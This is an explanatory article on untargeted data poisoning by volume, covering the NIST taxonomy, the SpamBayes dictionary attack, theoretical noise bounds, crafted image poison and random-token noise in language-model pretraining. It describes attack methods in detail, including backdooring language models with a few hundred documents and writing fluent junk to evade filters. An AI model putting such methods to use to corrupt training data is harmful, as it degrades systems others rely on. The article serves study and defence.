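# Untargeted data poisoning by volume: how irrelevant and scraped training data affects model accuracy

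## What untargeted poisoning by volume means

Untargeted data poisoning means adding or altering training data in a way that lowers a machine-learning model's overall performance. Researchers also call it indiscriminate or availability poisoning. An attacker can attempt it with a few carefully computed examples, or by volume, adding so much irrelevant, repeated or low-quality material that it makes up a noticeable part of the training data.

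The same thing can happen without an attacker. Developers of language models collect much of their text from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. The web contains many broken pages, machine-generated text and duplicates. Some website owners add to this on purpose by serving endless useless pages to AI companies' crawlers. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, and published results range from almost no effect to training runs that fail outright.

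### Training, accuracy and loss

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A spam filter, for example, is trained on emails labeled "spam" or "legitimate". The training program feeds a batch of emails to the model, compares its outputs with the labels, computes a penalty for the mismatch (the loss), and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. It then repeats these steps with the next batch. This procedure doesn't check whether a label is right or whether an email is worth learning from, so a bad example changes the parameters by the same mechanism as a good one.

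A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Developers measure its accuracy by testing it on labelled examples kept out of training. If an email filter sorts 970 of 1,000 held-out emails correctly, its accuracy is 97%. Accuracy on the training emails would mean little, because a large model can memorise them. In poisoning experiments, the held-out set also has to be clean, since otherwise the score would partly measure how well the model reproduces the poison.

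A language model's training set is plain text, which software first splits into tokens (words or parts of words). At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Next-token loss is the average of these penalties over a whole text, so lower is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to giving the correct token roughly a one-in-twenty chance.

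Language model pretraining uses no human labels because the correct answers come from the text itself. This lets developers train on trillions of tokens, but it also means they can train on gibberish as easily as on an encyclopedia.

Next-token loss is only a stand-in for what users care about. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on text that contained random noise. One model had a lower loss than another but did worse on some classification tasks. Loss and task accuracy usually improve together, but a result about one may not hold for the other.

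### Three aims of poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, AI 100-2. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during the training stage. In data poisoning, the adversary inserts or modifies some of the training examples. Model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model's parameters directly, is a different problem and mostly irrelevant to web text.

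Availability poisoning, as NIST calls it, degrades a model on all inputs until people can no longer rely on it. Spam filters were an early target. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which spam messages included long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter trained on those messages began to associate ordinary words with spam, and so flagged legitimate mail.

Targeted poisoning is meant to cause errors on a few chosen inputs. An attacker might want the filter to discard one company's invoices and otherwise work as before. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase that gets any email past the filter. The attacker then has to control both the training data and the later input, and according to Vassilev and colleagues no other attack in the literature requires both. NIST classifies targeted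 and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations, because the system keeps running but produces the outputs the attacker wants.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists "clean performance" among the measures of a successful attack. The compromised model should behave almost exactly like the original on unpoisoned inputs, so that nobody gets suspicious. An untargeted attacker, by contrast, wants accuracy on those inputs to fall.

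This makes untargeted poisoning easier to notice. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) adds that most such attacks are suited to victims who train their own models, because a customer who receives a finished model from outside would test it and send it back. A drop in performance can be harder to notice in a web-scale language model, because a developer who has never trained on a cleaner version of the same crawl has no obvious figure to compare with.

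Lowering a model's overall accuracy also takes more material than planting a backdoor, because the useful data in the training set counteracts the poison. In one set of experiments on language models, about 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, presumably because nothing else in the data contradicts what the model learns about the trigger.

Authors use all these terms loosely. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reserves "availability attack" for methods that perturb the entire training set and treats indiscriminate poisoning as separate. Fendley and colleagues mention a usage in which an attack on a classifier is "untargeted" if any wrong label counts as success, regardless of how many inputs the attack affects. NIST's broader sense is more useful for web text, since no outsider controls a whole crawl.

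NIST's index lists data poisoning among the availability attacks on generative models, but its passage on poisoning these models describes only backdoors and targeted attacks. The review by Fendley and colleagues also centres on triggers. Much of the evidence on volume therefore comes from researchers who study data quality and training stability and were not considering an attacker.

### Four kinds of added material

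Irrelevant data carries little or no information about the tasks the model is meant to do. One example is a page of hash codes, which are strings like 7be04c19 that software computes from files to identify them. These strings look random to both people and machines. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) name such codes as one real source of random noise in web corpora.

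Mislabelled data pairs a sensible input with a wrong answer, such as a phishing email with the label "legitimate". When attackers do this deliberately, it is called label flipping. They need no knowledge of the victim's model, but Vassilev and colleagues note that they may have to mislabel a large percentage of the training set to degrade the model's overall performance. Language-model training has no separate labels to flip. The nearest equivalent is text in which the wrong token comes next, as in false statements or scrambled words.

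Repeated data may be of good quality. For example, an accurate, fluent press release might appear on ten thousand websites. The model has little left to learn from it after the first few copies, but each further copy takes as much computation to process as a new document would.

Mathematically crafted data is the product of an optimisation. The attacker looks for a set of poison examples D_p that solves

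maximise L(D_test, w*) over D_p, where w* = the w that minimises L(D_train + D_p, w).

Here L is the loss, w stands for the model's parameters, and w* is the parameters the victim's model ends up with after training on the poisoned data. A typical poisoned example is an image with small, computed changes to its pixels. The problem is "bilevel" because one optimisation sits inside another. To evaluate a candidate set exactly, the attacker would have to train the model on it. This is feasible for a small classifier but infeasible for an outsider attacking a large language model, although the attacker can compute the poison on a smaller substitute model and hope that it transfers. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that the existing attacks that used only the training data were weak and often failed even against ordinary deep networks.

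The effect of poisoning by volume depends on how much of the training set the material takes up, whereas crafted poison relies on the design of each example. Irrelevant and repeated text are the clearest cases. Mislabelled data also counts when the labels are wrong at random and in bulk.

### The mixture formula

One equation describes a training set of this sort:

P_mix = (1 − α)P_clean + αP_junk

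P_clean is the probability distribution of the clean data, which gives the chance of drawing any particular example. P_junk is the same for the junk, and P_mix is the distribution that the model trains on. The poison share, α, is the fraction of examples or tokens that is poison or junk. With 8 million clean documents and 2 million junk ones, α is 0.2. Statisticians call this formula the Huber contamination model, and Ru and colleagues use it for random noise in language-model training.

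Because loss is an average, the loss of any given model on the mixture splits in the same proportions:

L_mix = (1 − α)L_clean + αL_junk

Suppose a model has a loss of 3 on clean text, and 5% of its training tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. No model can predict those tokens, so the best achievable loss on them is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. The loss on the mixture is then 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 10.8 = 3.39. This is 13% higher than the loss on clean text, even though the model may predict clean text as well as before. Useful experiments therefore report loss on held-out clean text.

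The formula does not specify whether the junk is added to the clean data or replaces some of it. Zhang and colleagues tested both, and the same α can leave quite different amounts of the original information. In their "inserting" condition, a document of n tokens receives nα/(1 − α) extra noise tokens, so at α = 0.2 a 1,000-token document grows to 1,250 tokens and keeps all of its original text. In "overwriting", each token is replaced with noise with probability α, so the same document stays at 1,000 tokens, of which only about 800 are original.

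Both conditions also put noise inside documents, so clean tokens can have junk in the text before them. The mixture formula fits best when each document is entirely clean or entirely junk.

### Attack and pollution

Intent does not affect the training procedure. If two training sets contain the same bytes in the same order, the training program processes them the same way, even if the junk in one came from a saboteur and the junk in the other came from a misconfigured server.

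Security researchers nevertheless include intent in their definitions of poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the deliberate injection of crafted malicious samples, and the NIST taxonomy explicitly excludes failures that arise without an adversary. By those definitions, an accidental page of garbled characters is pollution, not poisoning. It still counts towards α, and an experiment on accidental noise is good evidence about an attack that uses the same noise.

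Ru and colleagues trace random text in crawls to decoding errors, unmaintained websites and measures that sites take against crawlers. Such text tends to look odd, so filtering (removing documents from a crawl by rules or classifiers before training) can catch it. Many defences against poisoning also assume that poisoned examples differ from ordinary ones. An attacker who knows the filter can evade it by instead writing useless text that is fluent and grammatical. *SAGE* (2026) makes a similar observation about classifiers, where "clean-label" poison (examples whose content the attacker alters while leaving the label correct) survives inspections that would expose a flipped label at once.

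NIST calls attacks designed with knowledge of the defence "adaptive". Accidental pollution is not designed to evade a filter, so a filter's record against it probably overstates how well the filter would perform against an attacker who understands it.

An attacker who puts text on a web page cannot be sure that a crawler will fetch it or that it will pass the filters. The chance that the text ends up in the final training corpus is its inclusion probability. When this probability is low, an attacker poisoning by volume must publish many times more text than they want the model to train on.

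### Lower accuracy and wasted computation

Junk in a training set can make the model worse and waste computation. A worse model may have lower accuracy, have higher loss on clean text, or store fewer facts (the number of bits of factual information a model stores per parameter is its knowledge capacity). Junk wastes computation because developers have a compute budget, the total arithmetic available for training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model of fixed size, each token uses about the same amount of that budget whether or not it is informative.

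Suppose the budget covers 10 billion tokens and α is 0.2. The model then gets 8 billion useful tokens. If the junk only takes up room, the developer can recover all the lost quality by training for 25% longer on a proportionally larger dataset, and the only lasting harm is the expense of the extra training. If the junk also interferes with what the model learns from the clean text, this extra training will not fully make up the loss.

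Ru and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing noisy and clean models twice. They first compared them after the same total number of training steps, which puts the noisy model at a disadvantage because it has processed less clean text. They then compared them after the same number of steps on clean text. The gap was small in the first comparison and smaller in the second, which suggests that part of it arose because noise displaced clean text. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) accounts for computation separately by reporting, besides the loss on clean text, how many fewer training tokens its method needs to match the final loss of ordinary training.

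The two harms, lower accuracy and wasted computation, can occur independently. Flipping labels in an existing data set lowers accuracy but adds no examples, so training takes no more computation than before. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) describes "sponge" poisoning, which aims to make the finished model slower at producing predictions. This wastes computation during use and does not depend on the model making more errors. Some of the random noise that Zhang and colleagues injected made training diverge, meaning that the loss climbed and did not come back down. Unless engineers can restart such a run from an earlier saved copy, the computation is wasted and produces no usable model.

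## How added data lowers a classifier's accuracy

The filter in the 2008 spam-filter attack mentioned above is simple enough to work through by hand. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads at the time. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and every attack message enters the training set labelled as spam. These labels are correct, and the damage comes from the ordinary words in the messages.

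### The dictionary attack

SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

P(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the fraction of spam training messages that contain the word, and h is the same fraction for legitimate messages.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The word "renewal" appears in 2 of the spam messages (0.04%) and 20 of the legitimate ones (0.4%), so its score is 0.04 / 0.44, or 0.09. An attacker then sends 100 emails that each contain an entire dictionary. After retraining, "renewal" appears in 102 of 5,100 spam messages (2%). Its score rises to 2 / 2.4, or 0.83, although the legitimate mail has not changed.

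The scores of common words change much less. If "meeting" appears in 50 spam and 500 legitimate messages, its score also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises it only to 0.23. Most of the harm therefore comes from less common words, because too few earlier messages contain them to outweigh the 100 new ones.

SpamBayes then pulls the score of a rarely seen word towards a default value x:

f(w) = (k·x + N·P(w)) / (k + N)

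N is the number of training messages that contain the word, and k sets how strongly the score is pulled toward x. The pull offers little protection against the attack, because the attack gives every word a large N. With x = 0.5 and k = 1, a word that appeared in none of the old mail starts with a neutral score of 0.5. After the attack, it has appeared in 100 messages, all spam, and its score is 0.995.

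SpamBayes scores a new email by using a statistical test to combine the scores of up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5. By default, it labels the email legitimate if the result is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Raising a word's score never lowers the email's score, and adding a word to an attack email does not change any other word's score. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's correspondence therefore does best to include as many words as possible.

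Nelson and colleagues tried this with two word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list included slang and misspellings that the dictionary lacked. Their ordinary mail came from a public corpus of 92,189 emails, made up of messages from the energy company Enron and added spam. They drew a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

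With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training data, the Usenet attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary version did less harm but still lowered accuracy significantly. Neither attack had much effect on how the filter classified real spam. But users would have to search their spam folders for lost messages, and Nelson and colleagues concluded that most people would gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

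The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At a 2% share, the Usenet attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set, so they made up 86% of the combined tokens. SpamBayes records only whether a word occurs in a message, so a 90,000-word email affects the score of each word in it as much as a short email would. A language model has no equivalent rule, and poisoning 1% of its training tokens is a much smaller contamination than poisoning 1% of the messages was here.

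Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each suspicious message and rejects the message if including it lowers the filter's accuracy too much. In a preliminary experiment, the defence identified every dictionary email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

### A limit that applies to every algorithm

A better filter would have lost less than 36% of its legitimate mail, but some loss can be unavoidable. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), proved that once the corrupted share of the training data reaches

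α = ε / (1 + ε)

no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε. For a target error of 10%, the threshold is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. For example, a training set might contain 1,100 messages labelled legitimate (900 personal letters, 100 newsletters and 100 invoices) and 1,100 labelled spam (900 obvious scams, 100 newsletters and 100 invoices). In the first situation, newsletters are legitimate and invoices are spam, and an attacker has added the 100 invoices labelled legitimate and the 100 newsletters labelled spam. In the second, invoices are legitimate and newsletters are spam, and the attacker has added the 100 newsletters labelled legitimate and the 100 invoices labelled spam. In both, the attacker controls 100 of the 1,100 messages under each label, or 9.1%.

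A filter that guesses wrong will misclassify 10% of the genuine messages in each class, legitimate and spam. Collecting more messages in the same proportions or using a faster computer doesn't help.

The theorem assumes a very strong adversary, which knows the correct rule, the distribution of the clean data and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The learner must succeed for every distribution of clean examples. The formula therefore limits what can be guaranteed under the worst conditions. It does not predict that 9.1% of accidental junk will cause a 10% error rate.

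Solved for error, the formula gives an unavoidable worst-case error of α / (1 − α), where α is the poison share. That is about 1% for a poison share of 1% and 25% for a share of 20%. SpamBayes had a far higher error at a 1% share, so most of its losses came from the way it scores words. Kearns and Li also showed that, given enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples achieves error ε if the corrupted share is below ε/4. Finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

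Random label errors are much less harmful than errors chosen by an adversary. For tasks with two classes, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy if each label flips independently with a fixed probability below one half. With an adversary, however, the noise rate essentially limits how low the classifier's error can go.

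### Why neural networks tolerate random labels

Neural networks also tolerated very high levels of random labelling in practice. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of images with labels drawn at random. They used the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many categories).

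Researchers added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for each clean one, so 99% of the training data was poisoned. A convolutional network, a type of neural network that looks for small patterns across an image, still classified 91% of test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels per clean label, a deep network reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, with five per clean label, a network's top five guesses included the correct category more than 70% of the time.

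This is because random errors largely cancel out. If one correctly labelled picture of a "7" is accompanied by 100 randomly labelled ones, about ten of the random labels will be "7" by chance. The right digit then has about 11 of the 101 labels, and each wrong digit has about ten. A network that minimises its average loss should give the right digit a probability of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%. These probabilities are close to the 10% of a blind guess, and the network's loss on the noisy labels, about 2.30, is practically the same as for guessing. But a classifier outputs the most probable category, which is still the right one.

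During training, the same cancellation happens within each batch. Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128 images, so at 100 to one a typical batch contained only one or two images with guaranteed labels. The other images pushed the parameters in conflicting directions, leaving a weak net push towards the right answer. The researchers describe this as a smaller effective batch size. They also found that a lower learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) worked better for noisier data. They tried four learning rates at every noise level and kept the best. A developer unaware of the noise might not make this adjustment.

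This experiment is also a favourable case for the network because all the clean examples stayed in the training set, however much noise the researchers added. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples hurt accuracy more than adding incorrect ones. Earlier studies had often mixed the two effects by corrupting labels in a set of fixed size.

*Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Google Research, 2020) used web images with wrong labels to build ten datasets, in which these images replaced up to 80% of the clean ones. Such errors have causes, so a web image wrongly labelled "ladybird" probably looks more like a ladybird than a random image would. In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assumed that errors come from a random process, so their results are of little use for predicting the effect of an opponent who chooses each example.

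### Crafted poison

Lu, Kamath and Yu tested such an opponent in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attack, TGDA, computes small changes to training images and leaves the labels correct. They added poisoned images equal to 3% of the clean training set and compared the damage with that from the same number of flipped labels. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

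| Data and model | No poison | Flipped labels | Crafted poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 90.83% | 89.56% |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 97.99% | 96.54% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 99.12% | 98.02% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 68.99% | 65.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 94.79% | 89.41% |

Flipped labels lowered the neural networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while crafted images lowered it by between 1.1 and 5.5 points. The largest drop was in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, whose error rate roughly doubled, from about 5% to almost 11%.

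The attacker in these experiments knows the training data, the type of model and the training procedure, but has no access to the test data. The attacker can do without knowing the exact type of model, but needs a reasonable substitute for it. On MNIST, poison computed against a convolutional network also lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison made specifically for that network. Poison computed against logistic regression, a simple linear model, lowered the two neural networks' accuracy by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. The attack also requires a lot of computation. Poisoning ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

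Publishing more of this poison has diminishing returns. Accuracy fell further as the amount of poison grew, but at large amounts the loss was much smaller than the poison's share of the data.

In a later attack, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, added poisoned images to every training batch of a small convolutional network learning CIFAR-10. When 1% of the images were poisoned, three of four runs diverged, and accuracy fell to around 10%, the level of random guessing. According to the paper, no previous data-poisoning attack had made a neural network useless in this way.

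Their attacker has far more access. It sees the model's current parameters throughout training, knows how the training program updates them, and holds a separate dataset similar to the victim's. It does not see the clean images in each batch, but at every step it can make new poison suited to the current model. Lu, Kamath and Yu's attacker has to finish all its images before the victim starts training. Both groups trained with ordinary gradient descent, so the repeated access probably explains much of the difference in damage. Somebody posting material on a website lacks that access, since a scraped page is already fixed when training begins.

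The attack's effect also depended heavily on the training method. The runs that diverged used plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters by the average gradient of each batch, scaled by the learning rate. With Adam, a common alternative that normalises the size of these moves, the attack did not make the model useless. The best accuracy on held-out images fell from 67.1% to 66.3% at a 1% share, and to 62.1% at 20%.

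Even with Adam, the poison still wasted computation. The clean run reached its best accuracy after four passes through the training data, while the run with 20% poison took 22 passes to reach a lower peak. Bouaziz and colleagues consider slowing down training an attack in itself, because large models are expensive to train.

### What decides the damage

Larger and more flexible networks generally lose less accuracy to random labels. In the MNIST experiment with 100 random labels per clean one, a perceptron, which has no intermediate layers, reached about 40% accuracy, while the convolutional network reached 91%. A simple model has to fit all the training data with one set of weights, so errors in one part of the data affect its answers elsewhere. Lu (2025) also reports, in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, that neural networks resist accuracy-lowering attacks much better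 than linear models do.

Higher capacity protects a model less reliably against crafted poison. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 was by far the more accurate of the two networks in the table, but it lost more points of accuracy than the smaller one. Bouaziz and colleagues found that their attack also worked on a vision transformer (an image model similar in design to language models) trained with Adam, but it was much less effective and needed higher shares of poison.

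The harm from plain junk depends even more on whether the added examples resemble real inputs. Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with three kinds of randomly labelled image. Mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did the most harm. Images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, lowered accuracy about half as much. White noise, meaning random pixels with the same average and spread as the real photographs, caused no noticeable drop in accuracy at any level they tried. A network can apparently learn to respond to noise without changing how it responds to real photographs. The spam dictionary attack, by contrast, did harm because its emails were made of words that also appear in legitimate mail.

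Irrelevant data is therefore the weakest poison for an image classifier, at least when the developer keeps all the clean data and has the resources to train on the extra material. Random text may not be as harmless to a language model, because the model has to learn to predict that text.

Bouaziz and colleagues compared three kinds of poison in which the attacker crafts each example: poison with unrestricted pixel values, valid images, and slight alterations of real photographs. The attack weakened as the restrictions tightened. Random mislabelled images do more harm when they resemble real data, but requiring crafted images to resemble it limits what the attacker can change.

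Developers often take a network that has learned general visual features and adapt it to a specialised field such as medical imaging. Lu found that models were significantly more vulnerable to poisoning when the new subject matter differed drastically from that of their earlier training.

Wrong labels do the most damage when they repeat the same error, because one wrong label can then become more common than the right one. Random errors are spread over many categories, which makes this less likely. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one, gradually making the noise favour particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label became almost as frequent as the right one. It made little difference whether the favoured errors were between digits that networks often confuse.

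One result from the same paper as the table does not fit this explanation well. Adding as many label-flipped MNIST images as there were clean ones lowered the accuracy of the paper's two neural networks by only 0.1 and 0.07 points. All images of a digit were given the same wrong label, so vote-counting alone would have produced something much closer to a tie between the right and wrong labels.

A network can learn despite many random labels if it has enough clean examples. With ten random labels per clean label, the MNIST network needed about 2,000 clean examples to reach 90% accuracy. With 50 per clean label, it needed about 10,000. Accuracy was poor below such a threshold, and more data helped little well above it. Across the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, the number of clean examples required grew slightly faster than the noise level.

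If a dataset has r random labels for each clean one, the correct label leads each wrong label by 1/(1 + r) of all labels. Distinguishing that lead from chance takes a total number of examples roughly proportional to (1 + r)². Only one example in 1 + r is clean, so the number of clean examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 + r.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that two older attacks using crafted poison became less effective as the training set grew, even though the poison stayed at 3% of its size. Tests on a few hundred or a thousand images, which were common in earlier research, therefore tend to exaggerate the threat to a full dataset. Lu later developed a method for calculating the smallest amount of poison that could push a given model to a chosen set of bad parameters.

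Compensating with more data requires much more processing, though. In the MNIST experiment, the network with ten random labels per clean label reached 90% accuracy with 22,000 training examples in total. With 50 random labels per clean label, reaching the same accuracy took 510,000 examples, about 23 times as many to process on each pass through the data.

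## What random and scrambled text does to a language model

Unlike an image classifier, a language model has to learn to predict the junk in its training data. A model of a given size can represent only a limited amount, so random text might use up capacity that the model needs for real text. In most experiments this effect is small. The damage is worst when the noise is inside real documents, or when the model can't distinguish the bad text from the good.

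### Random tokens in separate blocks

Ru and colleagues trained models with the design and size of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from OpenAI. Their clean text was OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. For noise, they drew tokens at random from the vocabulary of about 50,000, making about 100 of them more frequent because real gibberish pages also favour some tokens. They appended the noise to the training set at a share of 1%, 5% or 20%. Nearly every 1,024-token training window therefore contained only real text or only noise.

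At 5% noise, the loss on clean text ended about 0.2% higher than without noise, and at 20% about 1% higher. No run collapsed. A larger model with 774 million parameters gave a similar result at 5% noise, with a loss of 2.83 after 100,000 steps against 2.82 without noise. On text from Wikipedia and arXiv (an archive of scientific papers), the models trained with noise did better than the clean one. Ru and colleagues trained only one 124-million-parameter model per noise setting, so that advantage may be due to chance.

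The experiment was also a mild test. Each run processed about 197 billion tokens, so the clean model made about 25 passes over OpenWebText. The model with 20% noise still made about 20, and a few extra passes over the same text improve a model little.

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* describes a harsher test on C4, a filtered web corpus. The researchers replaced whole 2,048-token sequences with random tokens and measured the loss on clean text. Their 160-million-parameter models processed only about 655 million tokens in 10,000 steps, so the noise probably displaced text that the models had never seen.

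| Share of random sequences | Loss after 10,000 steps | Loss after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

With 50% noise, a model needs 20,000 steps to process as much real text as the clean model does in 10,000. Its loss at that point is 3.656, against 3.627 for the clean model. The noise itself therefore accounts for a difference of about 0.03. The clean model improved by a further 0.12 during its second 10,000 steps, so most of the 0.15 gap at 20,000 steps comes from missing real text. (This split is approximate, because the shorter and longer runs also lowered their learning rates at different speeds.)

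Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, express the same idea as a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^a + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the quality of the data, which can be as simple as one minus the share of corrupted tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to experiments. Lowering Q has the same effect as shrinking the dataset. In their tests on translation and ordinary English text, the effective amount of data fell less than proportionally as quality dropped. In the table above, it fell slightly more than proportionally, since 50% noise did a little worse than halving the data.

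The quality term in this formula does not depend on model size, N, so the formula predicts that a given level of corruption raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. Later experiments with much more junk contradict this.

### Effects on accuracy

Ru and colleagues also tested whether noise made their models less useful. They froze each model, ran labelled texts through it, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal features. The four tasks were sorting film reviews into two grades of sentiment, sorting film reviews into five grades, sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics, and judging customer reviews. The table shows average accuracy across them.

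| Noise in training data | Linear classifier | Two-layer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% random | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% random | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% random | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78% | 71.08% |

Random noise from the whole vocabulary made no consistent difference, even at 20%. The only clear drop came with Gaussian noise and a linear classifier. The researchers made this noise by drawing token numbers from a bell curve, so about 95% of the noise tokens came from roughly 2,000 neighbouring numbers in the vocabulary.

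Most of that drop came from the five-grade film reviews, where accuracy fell from 49.19% to 46.15%. Accuracy on newsgroup posts rose slightly. The two-layer classifier recovered the lost accuracy on average, so the model's features probably still contained the information, but in a form that a linear classifier could not easily use.

The model trained on Gaussian noise had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained on 5% random noise. This is the main evidence for the paper's warning that noise can harm a model in ways the loss does not show, but it is weak because it comes from one model and one of two classifiers.

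*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training* gives a stronger reason for the same concern. It reports results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. The score is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. For a model with one billion parameters, perplexity rose from 114 without noise to 130 at 5% noise and 160 at 15%. The rise from 114 to 160 is an increase in loss of 0.34. On PIQA, a two-choice test about everyday physical situations where guessing would score 50%, accuracy fell only from 62.7% to 61.6% at 15% noise.

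Predicting a word from distant context may be more fragile than recognising the sentiment of a review. None of these tests measures how many facts a model has stored. Ru and colleagues cite research in which low-quality data reduced that number by a factor of up to 20.

### Why the loss rises so little

Suppose a model has read some text x and must predict the next token w. If its training set mixed real documents with junk documents, the ideal prediction is

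P_mix(w | x) = (1 − π) · P_clean(w | x) + π · P_junk(w | x)

where π is the probability that x comes from a junk document. For text that is obviously real, π is close to zero and the junk drops out of the formula.

Ru and colleagues assume that real and junk text never overlap, so π is always 0 or 1. Under this assumption, the ideal prediction for real text is the same with or without junk in the training set, so a model with unlimited capacity and training would lose no accuracy on real text, whatever the poison share α.

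The assumption is not strictly true, because random tokens can occasionally spell out a real phrase, but it becomes a good approximation within a few tokens. Suppose 20% of documents are random, and 5% of real documents begin with "The", compared with about 1 in 50,000 random ones. After reading that one token, an ideal model would assign a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to the document being random.

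Even the initial uncertainty adds little to the penalty. Every real document is at least 1 − α times as likely under the mixture as under the clean distribution, so its total penalty can rise by at most −ln(1 − α). At 20% junk, that is 0.22, or about 0.0002 per token for a 1,024-token document.

Ru and colleagues measured a rise of about 1%, or roughly 0.03 per token, which is far more than this. The rest must come from the limits of real models and real training. To describe these limits, the paper treats fitting the noise as a trade. Let p_c be the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token in real text (e^−L, where L is the loss), and let p_n be the same for noise. The model can raise p_n by ε/k if it gives up ε of p_c. A large k means that a small improvement on noise costs a lot on real text. For small changes, this trade lowers the total training loss only if

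α · p_c > (1 − α) · k · p_n

When the condition holds, the best amount to give up is

ε = α · p_c − (1 − α) · k · p_n

This is always less than α · p_c, so the loss on real text rises by less than −ln(1 − α). At 5% noise, the limit is 0.05, which is 1.7% of a loss of 3. At 20% noise, it is 0.22, or 7.4%. The measured increases were well below both limits.

Purely random text has almost no patterns to learn, so a model gains little by devoting capacity to it. As this would suggest, the loss on the noise fell very slowly during training. Ru and colleagues also expected, from the same argument, that Gaussian noise would raise the loss on clean text less than random noise did because it is easier to predict, and their experiment confirmed this.

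The same reasoning has been extended to multilingual models, in which French text is "noise" for learning English. French and English rarely share long stretches of text, so learning one need not make the model worse at the other. The comparison is loose, though, because the two languages share a lot of structure and random tokens have none.

The argument covers only the best model that training could find, not how training gets there. It also assumes that the preceding text is enough to determine whether the next token is junk. If junk tokens are scattered through every document, this assumption fails at every position. An ideal model would then have to reserve a share α of its probability for junk at each position, which adds −ln(1 − α) to its loss on every token of clean test text. The added loss is 0.05 at 5% noise and 0.80 at 55%.

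### Noise that makes training fail

Zhang and colleagues scattered noise through real documents in this way and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training). Some of the runs with noise diverged, meaning that their loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged.

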